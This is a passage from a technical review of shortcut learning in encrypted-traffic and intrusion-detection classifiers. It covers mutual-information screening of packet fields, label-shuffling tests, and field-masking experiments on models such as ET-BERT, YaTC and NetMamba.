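Jerabek and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers mostly use the original versions of both CIC datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and ISCX-VPN, even though corrected versions exist. The errors in CIC-IDS-2017 include inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and duplicate flows. Traffic-CBM still used ISCX-VPN in 2026. Jerabek and colleagues also used CIC-IDS-2017 and UNSW-NB15 in their own comparison, with random splits, to match the conditions behind published scores.

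Flood found only a few corrected datasets among the 38 papers, though many of the papers predate the corrections. Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-based anomaly detection across datasets of varied integrity*, found that refined versions of CIC-IDS-2017 still contained anomalies. Even perfect labels would not change where the attackers' machines were or when the attacks took place. Changing those conditions requires new recordings, or real traffic of the kind Mahoney and Chan added.

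Researchers could switch to other datasets, but they would have to check those too. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) note in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that many recent datasets remain largely unknown and unanalysed.

### When attacks really do cluster

Real attacks also cluster in time and often come from a few machines. A flood may last ten minutes, and one computer may scan a whole network. Removing everything related to time and source could therefore make a detector worse.

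Mahoney and Chan accept a source address as a legitimate sign of an attack that forges its address, or of an attack on a service that requires a login, where new addresses are unusual. One flooding attack in the DARPA data used forged addresses from an unassigned range, and their one-byte detector could still find it in the mixed traffic. They reject the same clue for attacks on public web and mail servers, which constantly receive visitors from new addresses. In the university's traffic, 53% of the outside addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording. Flood considers a timestamp reasonable for data with a regular daily or weekly rhythm, such as the UGR'16 dataset.

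A feature can describe clustering without identifying the recorded attack. For example, the number of connections from one address in the past minute rises during any flood from a single source, while the address itself or the date matches only the flood in the training data. An operator may want to block that address once a detector has found an attack, but a blocklist can do this without a classifier.

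The harmless traffic in a dataset also has to include the clues found in the attacks, such as coming from outside the network. Real attackers are often outside, as they were in CIC-IDS-2017, but so are customers and employees working from home. If 1% of a company's outside connections are attacks, a rule that flags every outside connection will be wrong about 99% of the connections it flags. The same rule can look perfect on a dataset whose harmless traffic all comes from inside. To check whether a clue really indicates an attack, researchers can send harmless traffic along the attackers' route during the same hours, then test on an attack from another machine on another day.

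Even a legitimate clue may work only for the kind of attack in the recording. Kitsune, a detector that gives unusual traffic a high score, performed well on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices. Trustee's tree showed that Kitsune relied mainly on the number of packets per period, and the attack traffic arrived at about six times the normal rate. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the infected devices' scanning packets without changing their order, Kitsune's scores fell into the range for harmless traffic.

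## Finding suspect fields in the data and in the model

Before training a model, researchers can look for identifiers by measuring how closely each field follows the class labels. Once they have a model, they can rank the fields it relies on, retrain it on a single field or with one field removed, or imitate it with a tool such as Trustee. None of these checks overwrites a field's values, so the model never has to classify packets unlike those it saw in training.

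### Mutual information and its correction for chance

One common measure of how well a field X predicts the class Y is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} P(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here P(x,y) is the share of packets with both value x and class y, P(x) is the share with value x, and P(y) is the share with class y. Mutual information measures how much knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the class, on average, in bits. Ten equally common classes have an uncertainty, or entropy, of 3.32 bits, so the mutual information is 3.32 bits for a field that always reveals the class and should be zero for an unrelated field.

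Chance inflates the scores of fields with many values. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) compares a two-valued variable with a three-valued one, both unrelated to the label. In samples of 100, the three-valued variable scored higher 70% of the time, whereas an unbiased score would favor it 50% of the time. The score was Gini gain, which random forests use to choose splits, but mutual information has the same bias.

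Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the part of the score that luck would produce:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E[I]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - E[I]}$$

E[I] is the average mutual information after randomly shuffling the labels among the packets, and H is the entropy of the field or of the class. AMI is 1 when values and classes match one to one, and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. The measure comes from research on comparing ways of grouping data, which Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) surveyed in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*.

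The earlier thought experiment, with 10 classes, 1,000 flows and 50,000 packets, shows how AMI treats different identifiers:

| Field | Mutual information (bits) | Expected by chance (bits) | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop address, one per class | 3.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Session number, one per flow | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| A different value in every packet | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |

The session number reveals the class of every packet, just as the address does. It scores only 0.32 because the 1,000 numbers have an entropy of 9.97 bits, and the formula divides by the larger of the two entropies. By default, the *adjusted_mutual_info_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn divides by their average, which would raise the score to 0.49. AMI figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

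The last row of the table shows a more serious limit. If every packet has its own value, that value identifies the packet's label even after the labels are shuffled, so E[I] equals I(X;Y) and AMI is exactly zero.

### Why the result depends on binning

A raw TCP sequence number comes close to this extreme because it changes whenever the sender transmits data. The value repeats when a client only acknowledges a download, but in a direction that carries data, nearly every packet has a new value, so AMI on exact values can miss the field.

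Researchers can avoid this by grouping nearby values into bins. Suppose each flow in the thought experiment starts at a random sequence number, and the number rises with every packet without changing its first 16 bits:

| Treatment of the sequence number | AMI |
|---|---|
| Exact values | 0 |
| First 16 bits only | 0.32 |
| Ten equal bins over the whole range | About 0.02 |

Keeping the first 16 bits turns the field back into a session number. Grouping the values into ten wide bins hides the session number again, because each bin holds about 100 flows from all classes.

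Timestamps can need wide bins instead. In the example of mail recorded on Monday and video on Tuesday, exact timestamps in milliseconds would score close to zero if few packets shared a value. One-minute bins would score about 0.13, and two bins, one for each morning, would score 1. Because narrow bins are better at exposing identifiers of single flows and wide bins at exposing the order of recording, it is worth repeating the calculation at several widths before clearing a field.

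### BiasSeeker

*Bias in the Shadows* introduces BiasSeeker, a procedure that uses AMI to find suspect fields without training a classifier. The paper applies it to 19 public datasets covering VPN, malware and application classification. The procedure has these steps:

1. Extract every field of every packet with tshark, a program that decodes network protocols.
2. Convert the values to numbers, for example by turning each IP address into a 32-bit integer.
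3. Discard fields that are constant or nearly so, along with trivial ones such as the packet's position in the file.
4. Bin numerical fields whose distributions are very skewed or have several peaks.
5. Calculate the AMI between each field and the class, and keep the highest-ranked fields.
6. Have a person sort these by what they mean in the protocol, into leakage identifiers, relative artefacts and task-agnostic fields.
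7. Check each category with a test designed for it.

IP addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks. Hardware addresses and window size also scored high in the malware datasets, as did TLS fields, sequence numbers and TCP timestamps in the application datasets. The ranking reduces hundreds of fields to a short list, but a person still has to decide which fields on the list are shortcuts.

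A high AMI shows that a field, binned in a particular way, predicts the class in that dataset. The reason may be legitimate, as when video packets are longer than chat packets. A high AMI does not show that any model uses the field.

A low AMI proves even less. The paper argues that a shortcut should rank near the top because it must have some mutual information with the class, but having some doesn't guarantee a high rank, as the session number's score of 0.32 shows. AMI also scores each field separately. An IP checksum may predict little alone because it varies with the packet's length and IP ID, but the three fields together can reveal the sum of the addresses.

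Correcting for chance does not make the ranking entirely fair either. When Romano and colleagues tested a similar correction on correlation scores, unrelated variables scored zero on average, as intended, but those measured on fewer examples still ranked first too often. A field that only some packets contain, such as the TCP timestamp, could gain the same advantage if researchers leave out the packets without it.

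Another weakness is that AMI ignores how researchers split the data. A port number that appears in only one class cannot help with test packets unless it also appears in the test set. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* reports that 88% of Netflix's port and protocol combinations in ISCX-VPN occur in no other application, but these account for only 23% of Netflix packets. For BitTorrent, both figures are 98%. Random client ports could produce high figures even if they were unrelated to the application, because a rare value will usually appear in only one application by chance. Yu and colleagues address this by multiplying how much a field's values overlap between the training and test sets by how specific each value is to one class, so a field needs both to score highly.

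### Relative values and a second network

For sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, BiasSeeker compares the raw field with a relative version, such as the number of bytes since the start of the flow:

$$\Delta_{\text{AMI}} = \text{AMI}(X_{\text{raw}},Y) - \text{AMI}(X_{\text{relative}},Y)$$

A large positive difference means that the absolute value helps predict the class in ways the relative value does not. Malware datasets had the largest drops, especially for timestamps. *Bias in the Shadows* suggests that malware families may have fixed timing patterns. However, recording each family in a separate session would produce the same drop, and timing patterns in the malware itself should at least partly survive in the relative values.

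The similar AMI scores of raw and relative sequence numbers in VPN datasets do not support the paper's inference that these fields are not strong shortcuts, because AMI penalises the raw number for having many values. A raw number that fully reveals the class can score 0.32, the same as a relative number that provides about a third of the information. Blanking sequence and acknowledgement numbers also lowered NetMamba's accuracy by more than ten points on SurfsharkVPN, one of these datasets.

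For fields such as window size, BiasSeeker uses the comparison of a fast and a slow network described earlier. It estimates a smooth distribution of the field's values for each class on each network, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, and averages over the set of classes C:

$$\text{KL}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \text{KL}\big(P_1(X \mid y)\,\|\,P_2(X \mid y)\big)$$

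The divergence was 0.05 for the length field in the IP header and 2.36 for the window size. A high divergence shows that a field's values are distributed differently on the two networks, but that alone does not make the field an identifier, because a behavioural feature such as the gap between packets would also change on a slow network.

A field with a small divergence can still be a shortcut. If clients on both networks pick their ports at random from the same range, the two distributions will be almost identical, even though each port identifies a flow. *Bias in the Shadows* finds that checksums vary less between environments, but they still leak addresses.

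### Importance, single fields and removal

Feature importance describes which fields a trained model used. In a random forest, it is usually the total Gini gain from all the tests on a field. Gini gain is how much a test reduces the chance that two packets drawn from the same group belong to different classes. Since Gini gain favours fields with many possible values, a high rank for a port or sequence number can partly reflect chance patterns in the training data.

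For neural networks, researchers often use saliency maps, which measure how much the score for a class would change if each input byte changed slightly. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Per-packet Encrypted Network Traffic Classification*, Garcia, Bartlett and colleagues applied them to a network that classifies single packets from ISCX-VPN. The network labelled one email packet as a file transfer with 99% confidence, and the map was brightest at the IP addresses. But the researchers had set those bytes to zero before training, so they contained no information about the packet. The map showed how sensitive the network was to these bytes, which is different from what it had learned from them.

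Garcia and colleagues had more success when they used maps to decide how to retrain their network. The maps suggested that the network mostly used headers, so the team retrained it on the first 60 bytes of each packet instead of the first 1,500. The average F1 score for traffic types rose by about 2%, although the score for chat outside the VPN fell from 0.37 to 0.32.

Two other checks involve retraining with different fields. Training on one field alone shows whether that field is enough to predict the class. Removing one field and retraining shows whether the remaining fields can replace it. Yu and colleagues define the cost of removing field *f* under a split *S* as

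$$U_f^S = F_S(\text{all fields}) - F_S(\text{all fields except } f)$$

where F is macro-F1. For a classifier trained on field *f* alone, they measure how much the macro-F1, A, falls when they replace the per-packet split with *S*:

$$D_f^S = A_f^{\text{per-packet}} - A_f^S$$

They also ranked 22 fields by mutual information, random-forest importance, logistic regression weights and the accuracy of a one-field decision tree. They ran each method three times and counted how many of the 12 rankings had each field in the top five. The following table gives these counts for the 120 websites and the loss from changing to a per-flow split for ISCX-VPN. It also gives the loss from removing each field on both datasets. All losses are in points of macro-F1.

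| Field | Websites: top-five rankings | Websites: cost of removal | ISCX-VPN: loss alone when the split changes | ISCX-VPN: cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 11 of 12 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Destination address | 8 of 12 | −0.4 | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Source port | 0 of 12 | 0.1 | 43.1 | 0.0 |
| Destination port | 0 of 12 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Window size | 6 of 12 | 2.7 | 29.3 | 0.1 |
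| Sequence number | 0 of 12 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 0.2 |
| Acknowledgement number | 0 of 12 | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Packet length | 3 of 12 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

The checks often disagree, as they did for the destination port on ISCX-VPN. They also disagreed on the websites, where most rankings put the destination address in the top five but the classifier did slightly better without it.

The thought experiment shows how redundant identifiers could produce the port's two results. Suppose each flow has a random client port as well as a session number. Under a per-packet split, a classifier scores close to 100% with both fields, and removing either one alone does not lower its accuracy. Removing both lowers accuracy to 10%. A random forest would divide importance between the two fields, so each might seem less influential than it is.

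Yu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On ISCX-VPN, the drops from removing the two addresses and two ports one at a time add up to 2.3 points. Removing all four together, along with hardware addresses and frame numbers, caused a drop of 8.3 points under a per-flow split. The comparison is rough because the group removal included additional fields and the individual removals may have used a different split. If the individual removals also used a per-flow split, the client's port would have been of little use, which could equally explain why removing it made almost no difference. Researchers can test for redundancy directly by removing all the fields that identify the same thing together, under the split where they suspect memorisation.

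A field that isn't an identifier can also lose many points when the split changes. Packet length is a behavioural feature, but it lost 10.8 points because packets from one flow tend to have similar lengths. The ports lost about four times as much, which is harder to explain by behaviour. The losses for sequence and acknowledgement numbers may also be poor evidence about the raw fields, because tshark by default replaces the raw values with counts from the start of the flow.

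A large drop in score after removing a field is the clearest of these results, but it doesn't explain why the field was useful. Removing the source address lowered the score on the websites by 22.4 points, which shows that the classifier could not get the same information elsewhere. Whether the address will be as informative in use depends on how long the websites keep their servers and whether the same ones appear in the data the classifier receives.

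### Predicting the flow or machine

Researchers can test a whole set of features for identifiers by training the classifier to predict which flow or machine each packet came from, instead of which application. They keep some packets from every flow or machine for testing. If the classifier does much better than guessing on those packets, the features contain enough information to recognise individual flows or machines.

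Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021) used this test in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*. They recorded 1,600 hand movements by 40 children, half of whom had autism. A classifier trained on other movements by the same children identified the right child every time, compared with 2.5% of the time for guessing.

This result shows that the classifier could recognise the children, but not that a classifier trained to detect autism does so. The features aren't necessarily at fault either, since the way a child moves is the behaviour under study. Packet sizes may likewise identify a flow, because two visits to a website are rarely identical. In such cases, it is better to keep all the data from each child, flow or machine on one side of the train-test split than to delete the features.

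### Shuffling labels across whole groups

The next test measures how far the ability to recognise sources can raise a classifier's score. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, for medical data with many recordings per person:

1. Assign recordings to the training and test sets at random, so that most people have recordings in both.
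2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all recordings of one person the same new label.
3. Train a classifier on the new labels and test it against the new labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and compare the scores with the score for the true diagnoses.

A classifier can still score well by recognising whose recording it is, as with the random labels in the thought experiment. Shuffling the labels of individual recordings would not work, because one person's recordings would then have conflicting labels.

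The researchers applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, using voice recordings from 11 men with the disease and 11 without it. Each man had made at least 100 recordings. They measured the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random patient's recording a higher score than a random healthy person's. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) reports an AUC of 0.952 with the true diagnoses and a median of 0.954 with shuffled ones. About 58% of the shuffled runs did at least as well as the true labels, so the high score was no evidence that the classifier had learned anything about Parkinson's disease.

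In a second task, participants tapped on the phone's screen. The shuffled scores were again well above 0.5, but only 1.4% of them matched the score for the true diagnoses. The classifier had recognised people and had also learned something that distinguished the patients from the other participants.

Little objected that a split by person may produce low scores because the model underfits. Underfitting cannot explain a high score on shuffled labels, since there is no disease pattern for the model to learn. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some signs of underfitting in the tapping data but concluded that it could not explain the whole gap between the two splits.

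Scores slightly above chance need more care. In one of their simulations, the only difference between people was a real effect of the disease, yet the median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.55. When there are few people, shuffled labels often match the true groups for well over or well under half of them, and the classifier can use the imbalance. The laptop address in the thought experiment scored about 15% instead of 10% on random labels for the same reason.

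A classifier may have learned something real even if it does no better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. When Cavallo and colleagues split individual movements at random between the training and test sets, the classifier detected autism with 100% accuracy, which was not significantly better than with shuffled labels (p = 0.17). Accuracy was already at its maximum, so a real signal could not have raised it further. When they kept all of each child's movements in the same set, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance.

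The test also cannot detect a collection artefact, because shuffling the labels breaks the artefact's link to the class, as it did for the laptop address. If every patient had used one model of phone and every healthy person another, the classifier would score higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones, just as it would if it had learned about the disease. Age could have had a similar effect in mPower, where the patients were older on average, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched the two groups by age.

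For traffic, researchers can shuffle the application labels among flows and keep the per-packet split. Each flow normally has one label, so the method needs no changes. A thousand repetitions would take a lot of compute with a large neural network, but a few should be enough to distinguish a score near 100% from one near chance.

Shuffling among machines is harder, because one laptop usually runs several applications. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that their method does not directly apply when one person has several labels, and suggest restricting which labels can be exchanged. For traffic in which every laptop produced every class, this could mean giving each laptop its own random rearrangement of application names. One laptop's mail flows might all be relabelled "video", and another's "chat". A classifier trained on flows from every laptop could then score well only by recognising both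 the laptop and the application, so a high score would show that it can tell the machines apart.

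## Masking a field and measuring the loss

Masking a field means overwriting or deleting its values and measuring how far a classifier's score falls. The method suits neural networks that read raw bytes, because a researcher only needs to know where the field is. The two IP addresses, for instance, always occupy bytes 12 to 19 of the IPv4 header, counting from zero.

### Zeroing, randomising and removing

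Zeroing writes the same value into every packet, so the field can no longer distinguish packets. However, a model trained on unaltered data may have already learned to associate zero with a particular class. Some machines send an IP ID of zero in every packet. If those machines produced most of the video traffic in the training data, the model may label any packet with a zeroed IP ID as video.

The effect of randomising a field depends on how often the researcher draws a new value. Drawing one for every packet removes all of the field's information. Drawing one per flow hides the real address or port, but the new value works as a session number, so it still identifies the flow under a per-packet split. Researchers can also add one random offset to all the sequence numbers in a flow, which hides the starting value but keeps the differences between packets.

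Removing a field from a table of features only deletes a column, but removing it from raw bytes shifts all later bytes toward the start, which can cause errors in a model that has learned to find certain fields at certain positions.

### Test-only and matched masking

In test-only masking, researchers mask the field in the test data of a model they have already trained, which shows how the change affects that model. In matched masking, they mask the field in both the training and test data and train again, which shows how well a model can do if it never has the field.

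Let F(A→B) be the score after training on version A of the data and testing on version B, with R for the raw data and M for the masked data:

$$\text{test-only drop} = F(R \to R) - F(R \to M)$$

$$\text{matched loss} = F(R \to R) - F(M \to M)$$

Suppose the lookup table from the earlier thought experiment also receives packet sizes, which alone would be enough to label 60% of packets correctly. Under a per-packet split, it uses only the session numbers and scores 100%. Zeroing those numbers in only the test data reduces its accuracy to chance, 10%. Retraining it on packet sizes alone gives 60%. The test-only drop of 90 points measures how much this classifier depended on session numbers. The matched loss is 40 points, which is the accuracy lost even when the classifier can learn from packet sizes instead.

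If packet sizes identified every class perfectly, the matched loss would be zero. The original classifier would still fail on new flows, because it never learned to use the sizes. A small matched loss therefore does not show that a model already trained on the raw data will work on new flows.

Test-only masking can also change a classifier's answer when the masked field contains no information about the class. For example, the first byte of an IP header is usually 45 in hexadecimal, for the version and header length. If it is the same in every training packet, it can't help distinguish the classes. But a neural network still multiplies the byte by its weights, so zeroing it changes the later calculations.

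Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how unfamiliar input affects a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

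They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. When they removed the other twelve first, a linear model soon got worse without retraining, but a retrained one did not get worse at all. The formula for the data put the same random noise in all 16 features, so the first model had probably used the twelve to cancel it out.

Hooker and colleagues call their procedure "remove and retrain". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) considers it one of the more defensible tests of feature importance, although each measurement requires a full training run. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) also mentions the computation this takes and asks whether retraining is always necessary. The answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust a classifier already in use needs to test that classifier, and retraining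 produces a different one.

Zhao and colleagues tried both kinds of masking on ET-BERT. Its accuracy was 19.5% when they randomised session fields in the test data only, and 52.2% when they retrained it without those fields.

### The 348 masking experiments

Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran the largest set of matched tests. They trained ET-BERT and YaTC separately for each condition, on ten randomly chosen classes from CipherSpectrum and ten from CSTNET-TLS1.3. Using only ten classes from each dataset saved computing time and suited YaTC, whose developers had tested it on at most 20 classes.

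The researchers presented the traffic in 12 ways: as single packets, as bursts, and in ten ways that took bytes from one or both directions of a connection. Six of the 12 could draw several examples from the same connection, and they tested session and time fields only on those six. The table gives average accuracy over both datasets. The last row is calculated from their individual results.

| Fields randomised | Ways of presenting traffic | ET-BERT | YaTC |
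|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 96% | 90% |
| Addresses and ports | 12 | 51% | 62% |
| Addresses and ports | 6 | 63% | 60% |
| The same, plus IP ID, IP checksum, sequence and acknowledgement numbers | 6 | 57% | 55% |
| Addresses and ports, plus window size and TCP options | 6 | 57% | 56% |
| All of these, plus the server name | 6 | 49% | 49% |

Randomising addresses and ports lowered accuracy by far the most. After that, randomising the session fields lowered it by 5 or 6 points and randomising the time fields by 4 to 6. The fields were more useful than these small losses suggest, because a model without one group could use the other. On single packets from CSTNET-TLS1.3, YaTC was 90% accurate with only addresses and ports randomised. Randomising either the session fields or the time fields as well lowered this to 86%, but randomising both lowered it to 69%. ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97%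 to 96% without session fields, to 94% without time fields and to 83% without either.

When the researchers randomised only addresses and ports, they left the IP checksum unchanged, so it still depended on the real addresses. They randomised the checksum together with the session fields, so some of the loss they attribute to those fields may come from removing the remaining information about the addresses.

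Accuracy also differed widely between the datasets, which the overall averages don't show. With addresses and ports randomised, ET-BERT averaged 33% on CipherSpectrum and 70% on CSTNET-TLS1.3, and YaTC averaged 44% and 81%. In the worst case, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 10%, no better than guessing, when it read the first 640 bytes sent in one direction of a CipherSpectrum connection. YaTC fell from 84% to 51% on the same task, which shows that the masked traffic still contained useful information. YaTC read 1,600 bytes, which may explain part of its advantage.

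The server name mattered much less. In the CipherSpectrum tests that used the start of a connection, also randomising it lowered YaTC's average from 44% to 38% and ET-BERT's from 17% to 16%. ET-BERT's shorter input was unlikely to reach the server name. The name's position in the client's first TLS message also varies between browsers, so even YaTC did not always receive it.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested each model with its developers' standard data preparation. Randomising all the suspect fields cut average accuracy over the two datasets from 91% to 59% for ET-BERT and from 93% to 68% for YaTC. ET-BERT's preparation already discards the addresses and ports, so its 32-point loss must come mainly from the remaining TCP fields. YaTC's preparation hides the addresses and ports but keeps the IP checksum, which may account for some of its 25-point loss.

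These loss figures apply only to tasks with ten classes. The researchers report the same faults in preliminary tests with more classes, but separating ten websites without identifiers may be much easier than separating 120.

### Keeping only the encrypted payload

Researchers can also reverse the test by masking everything except one part of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls this "keep and retrain". Wickramasinghe and colleagues used this approach in their encrypted-payload tests, described earlier, which also included a version with random bytes. These are the average accuracies:

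| Encrypted bytes | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% | 30% |
| All replaced with the same value | 12% | 39% |
| Replaced with random values | 12% | 30% |

YaTC did just as well with random bytes as with the real ones, so it had not found any patterns in the encryption. It scored higher with a constant value because random bytes no longer obscured the payload's length. When the researchers also cut off part of the constant payload, YaTC's accuracy fell to 35% with a quarter removed and 31% with half removed. ET-BERT reads the payload as a continuous sequence without packet boundaries, and its score did not change.

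Masking can raise a score by removing noise. With addresses and ports randomised, ET-BERT was 50% accurate on the first bytes of one-way CSTNET-TLS1.3 traffic. Setting the payload to zero as well raised this to 68%. If a field contains both useful information and noise, the effects of removing them can offset each other, so that masking the field causes only a small loss of accuracy.

A payload can still contain useful bytes if part of it is unencrypted. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first five packets of each flow from the 120 websites. Shuffling the bytes within every payload lowered its accuracy from 90.4% to 63.3%. Shuffling only the first packet's payload lowered accuracy to 61.1%, while shuffling the other four left it at 89.0%. In this dataset, the first packet can contain a readable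 part of the server's handshake, and the later packets contain mostly encrypted data.

### The same mask with and without retraining

Yu and colleagues compared test-only and matched masking directly. They either set the IP addresses to zero or replaced them with new ones for each flow. ET-BERT classified single packets from the 120 websites, and the other two models classified the first five packets of each USTC-TFC flow. The scores are macro-F1:

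| Model | Mask | Unaltered | Test-only | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Zeroed | 82.4% | 4.3% | 35.3% |
| ET-BERT | New addresses | 82.4% | 5.4% | 33.0% |
| YaTC | Zeroed | 99.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| YaTC | New addresses | 99.4% | 89.0% | 99.4% |
| NetMamba | Zeroed | 99.4% | 86.4% | 99.4% |
| NetMamba | New addresses | 99.4% | 88.2% | 99.2% |

Zeroing the addresses only in the test data lowered YaTC's score by 11 points and NetMamba's by 13. Retraining recovered all of the loss. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drop mostly reflects the mismatch between training and test data. The original models may instead have relied on the addresses, while the retrained ones learned to use something else, as in the thought experiment with packet sizes. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but either way the addresses were not necessary for a high score on this dataset.

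The retrained models could have recovered their scores by switching to another identifier, such as a time to live or timestamp clock that differs between machines, rather than by learning what the applications and malware do. YaTC did much worse on USTC-TFC in the host-disjoint test described earlier. Researchers would need to combine that split with address masking to measure how much of the recovered score depends on recognising machines.

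ET-BERT recovered 31 points but was still 47 points below its original score. Giving each flow new addresses worked no better than zeroing the addresses. This is consistent with a test in which no flow appears in both the training and test data, because otherwise the new addresses would have served as session numbers.

### Small losses with one example per flow

*Bias in the Shadows* reports much smaller effects. The study tested masking the fields that BiasSeeker flagged as suspect, using NetMamba and a decision tree on six datasets. Each flow supplied one example, made from the headers and payloads of its first five packets, and the study split the flows 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. It appears to have fine-tuned NetMamba on each masked version. It averaged the results of three random samples of flows.

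The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy NetMamba lost when each group of fields was set to zero. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Dataset | Test flows per run (approx.) | Accuracy with all fields | Addresses and ports | Sequence and acknowledgement numbers | TCP timestamps | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021, 20 applications | 444 | 94.7% | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
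| CSTNET-TLS1.3, 18 websites | 711 | 98.9% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| ISCX-VPN, 13 classes | 612 | 88.5% | 5.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| SurfsharkVPN, 30 applications | 150 | 96.2% | 2.1 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| USTC-TFC, 20 classes | 1,000 | 98.0% | 1.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ransomware, 10 classes | 500 | 39.1% | 10.3 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |

The study tested 18 masks on each dataset, including randomised and relative versions of the fields. NetMamba's accuracy rose in 30 of the 108 tests, and 23 of those rises were on the two malware datasets. Many of the rises are small enough to be chance. At 39% accuracy, a single run with 500 test flows has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, and averaging three runs reduces this to a little over 1. Zeroing addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both NetMamba and the decision tree on all six datasets.

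Session fields mattered little in most of these tests because each flow supplied only one example. In the packet and burst tests by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, one connection could supply many examples.

This does not explain why the results for addresses differ, which depends more on the dataset and the form of the input. In one set-up, Wickramasinghe and colleagues gave YaTC input in almost the same form as NetMamba's: the first five packets in both directions, with 320 bytes from each. Randomising addresses and ports then lowered YaTC's accuracy from 96% to 95% on ten CSTNET-TLS1.3 websites. NetMamba lost 0.8 points from the equivalent mask on 18 websites, so the two studies agree when they use similar data. When YaTC received packets from only one direction, randomisation lowered its accuracy on the same ten websites from 94% to 80%. On CipherSpectrum, even with both directions, it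 lowered accuracy from 90% to 42%.

BiasSeeker's tests also masked only one group of fields at a time, so other suspect fields could replace the missing ones.

### What a drop can mean

A test-only drop can come from lost information, unfamiliar values or both. Retraining deals with the unfamiliar values, but a loss that remains can still have several causes:

| Possible cause of a matched loss | How to check |
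|---|---|
| The rest of the input lacks the field's information | See whether very different models lose about as much |
| The random values used as a mask add noise | Use a constant value instead |
| The model cannot use the information that remains | Train another model on the same masked data |
| The altered input no longer suits the pre-training | Pre-train again on masked data, or compare with a model that has had no pre-training |

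On SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba lost 1.1 points when the time to live was set to zero and 5.7 when it was replaced with independent random values. Both masks remove all of the field's information, so the random values themselves probably caused the extra loss. The model had few examples from which to learn to ignore them, with about 40 training flows in each of 30 classes. The decision tree lost 1.2 points with zeros and 1.8 with random values.

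The loss from masking also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested several models on the 120 websites, using a per-flow split and five packets from each flow. Masking addresses and ports lowered ET-BERT's macro-F1 from 85.2% to 60.0% and YaTC's from 92.9% to 74.4%. They then built ByteBERT, which has the same underlying network and training schedule as ET-BERT but reads one byte at a time instead of overlapping pairs. It scored 86.2% on the masked data, so the data still held enough information for a high score even though ET-BERT had lost 25 points.

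ET-BERT's overlapping byte pairs may have made its pre-training less useful. For four bytes a, b, c and d, the model takes the pairs ab, bc and cd as input. If the training task hides only bc, the model can recover it by copying b from the first pair and c from the last, without learning how the bytes depend on each other. ByteBERT can't take this shortcut because its tokens don't overlap.

These results make it harder to interpret the 47 points that ET-BERT did not recover in the test by Yu and colleagues. Zeroing the addresses may have removed information, made the input incompatible with pre-training, or both. Lost information has some support, because removing addresses also roughly halved the macro-F1 of Zhao and colleagues' random forest on single packets from these websites, and a random forest has no pre-training. A mismatch with pre-training is also less likely if Yu and colleagues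 started from ET-BERT's published weights, because ET-BERT's developers had removed the IP header before pre-training.

But ET-BERT may also have missed information that remained after masking. When Liu and colleagues masked addresses and ports, the best of their decision-tree models reached a macro-F1 of 63.7% on single packets, compared with 37.2% for ByteBERT and 16.2% for ET-BERT. However, the tree models' features included the IP checksum, which is calculated partly from the addresses, and most of the other header fields used to calculate it. Some of their advantage may therefore come from information about the masked addresses.

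NetMamba's 10.5-point loss from zeroing sequence and acknowledgement numbers on SurfsharkVPN is even harder to explain. Zeroing removes the distances between the numbers, which reveal how much data each side sent, but NetMamba lost about as much when the researchers kept those distances: 9.2 points when they replaced the numbers with the distances, and 10.9 when they randomised only the starting values. The decision tree lost between 0.5 and 1.4 points from the same three masks, so the remaining fields were enough to classify nearly all the flows. Damage to pre-training could explain why only NetMamba lost so much, but it lost less than 3 points from the same masks on every other dataset.

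## Pruning, randomising and re-encoding fields

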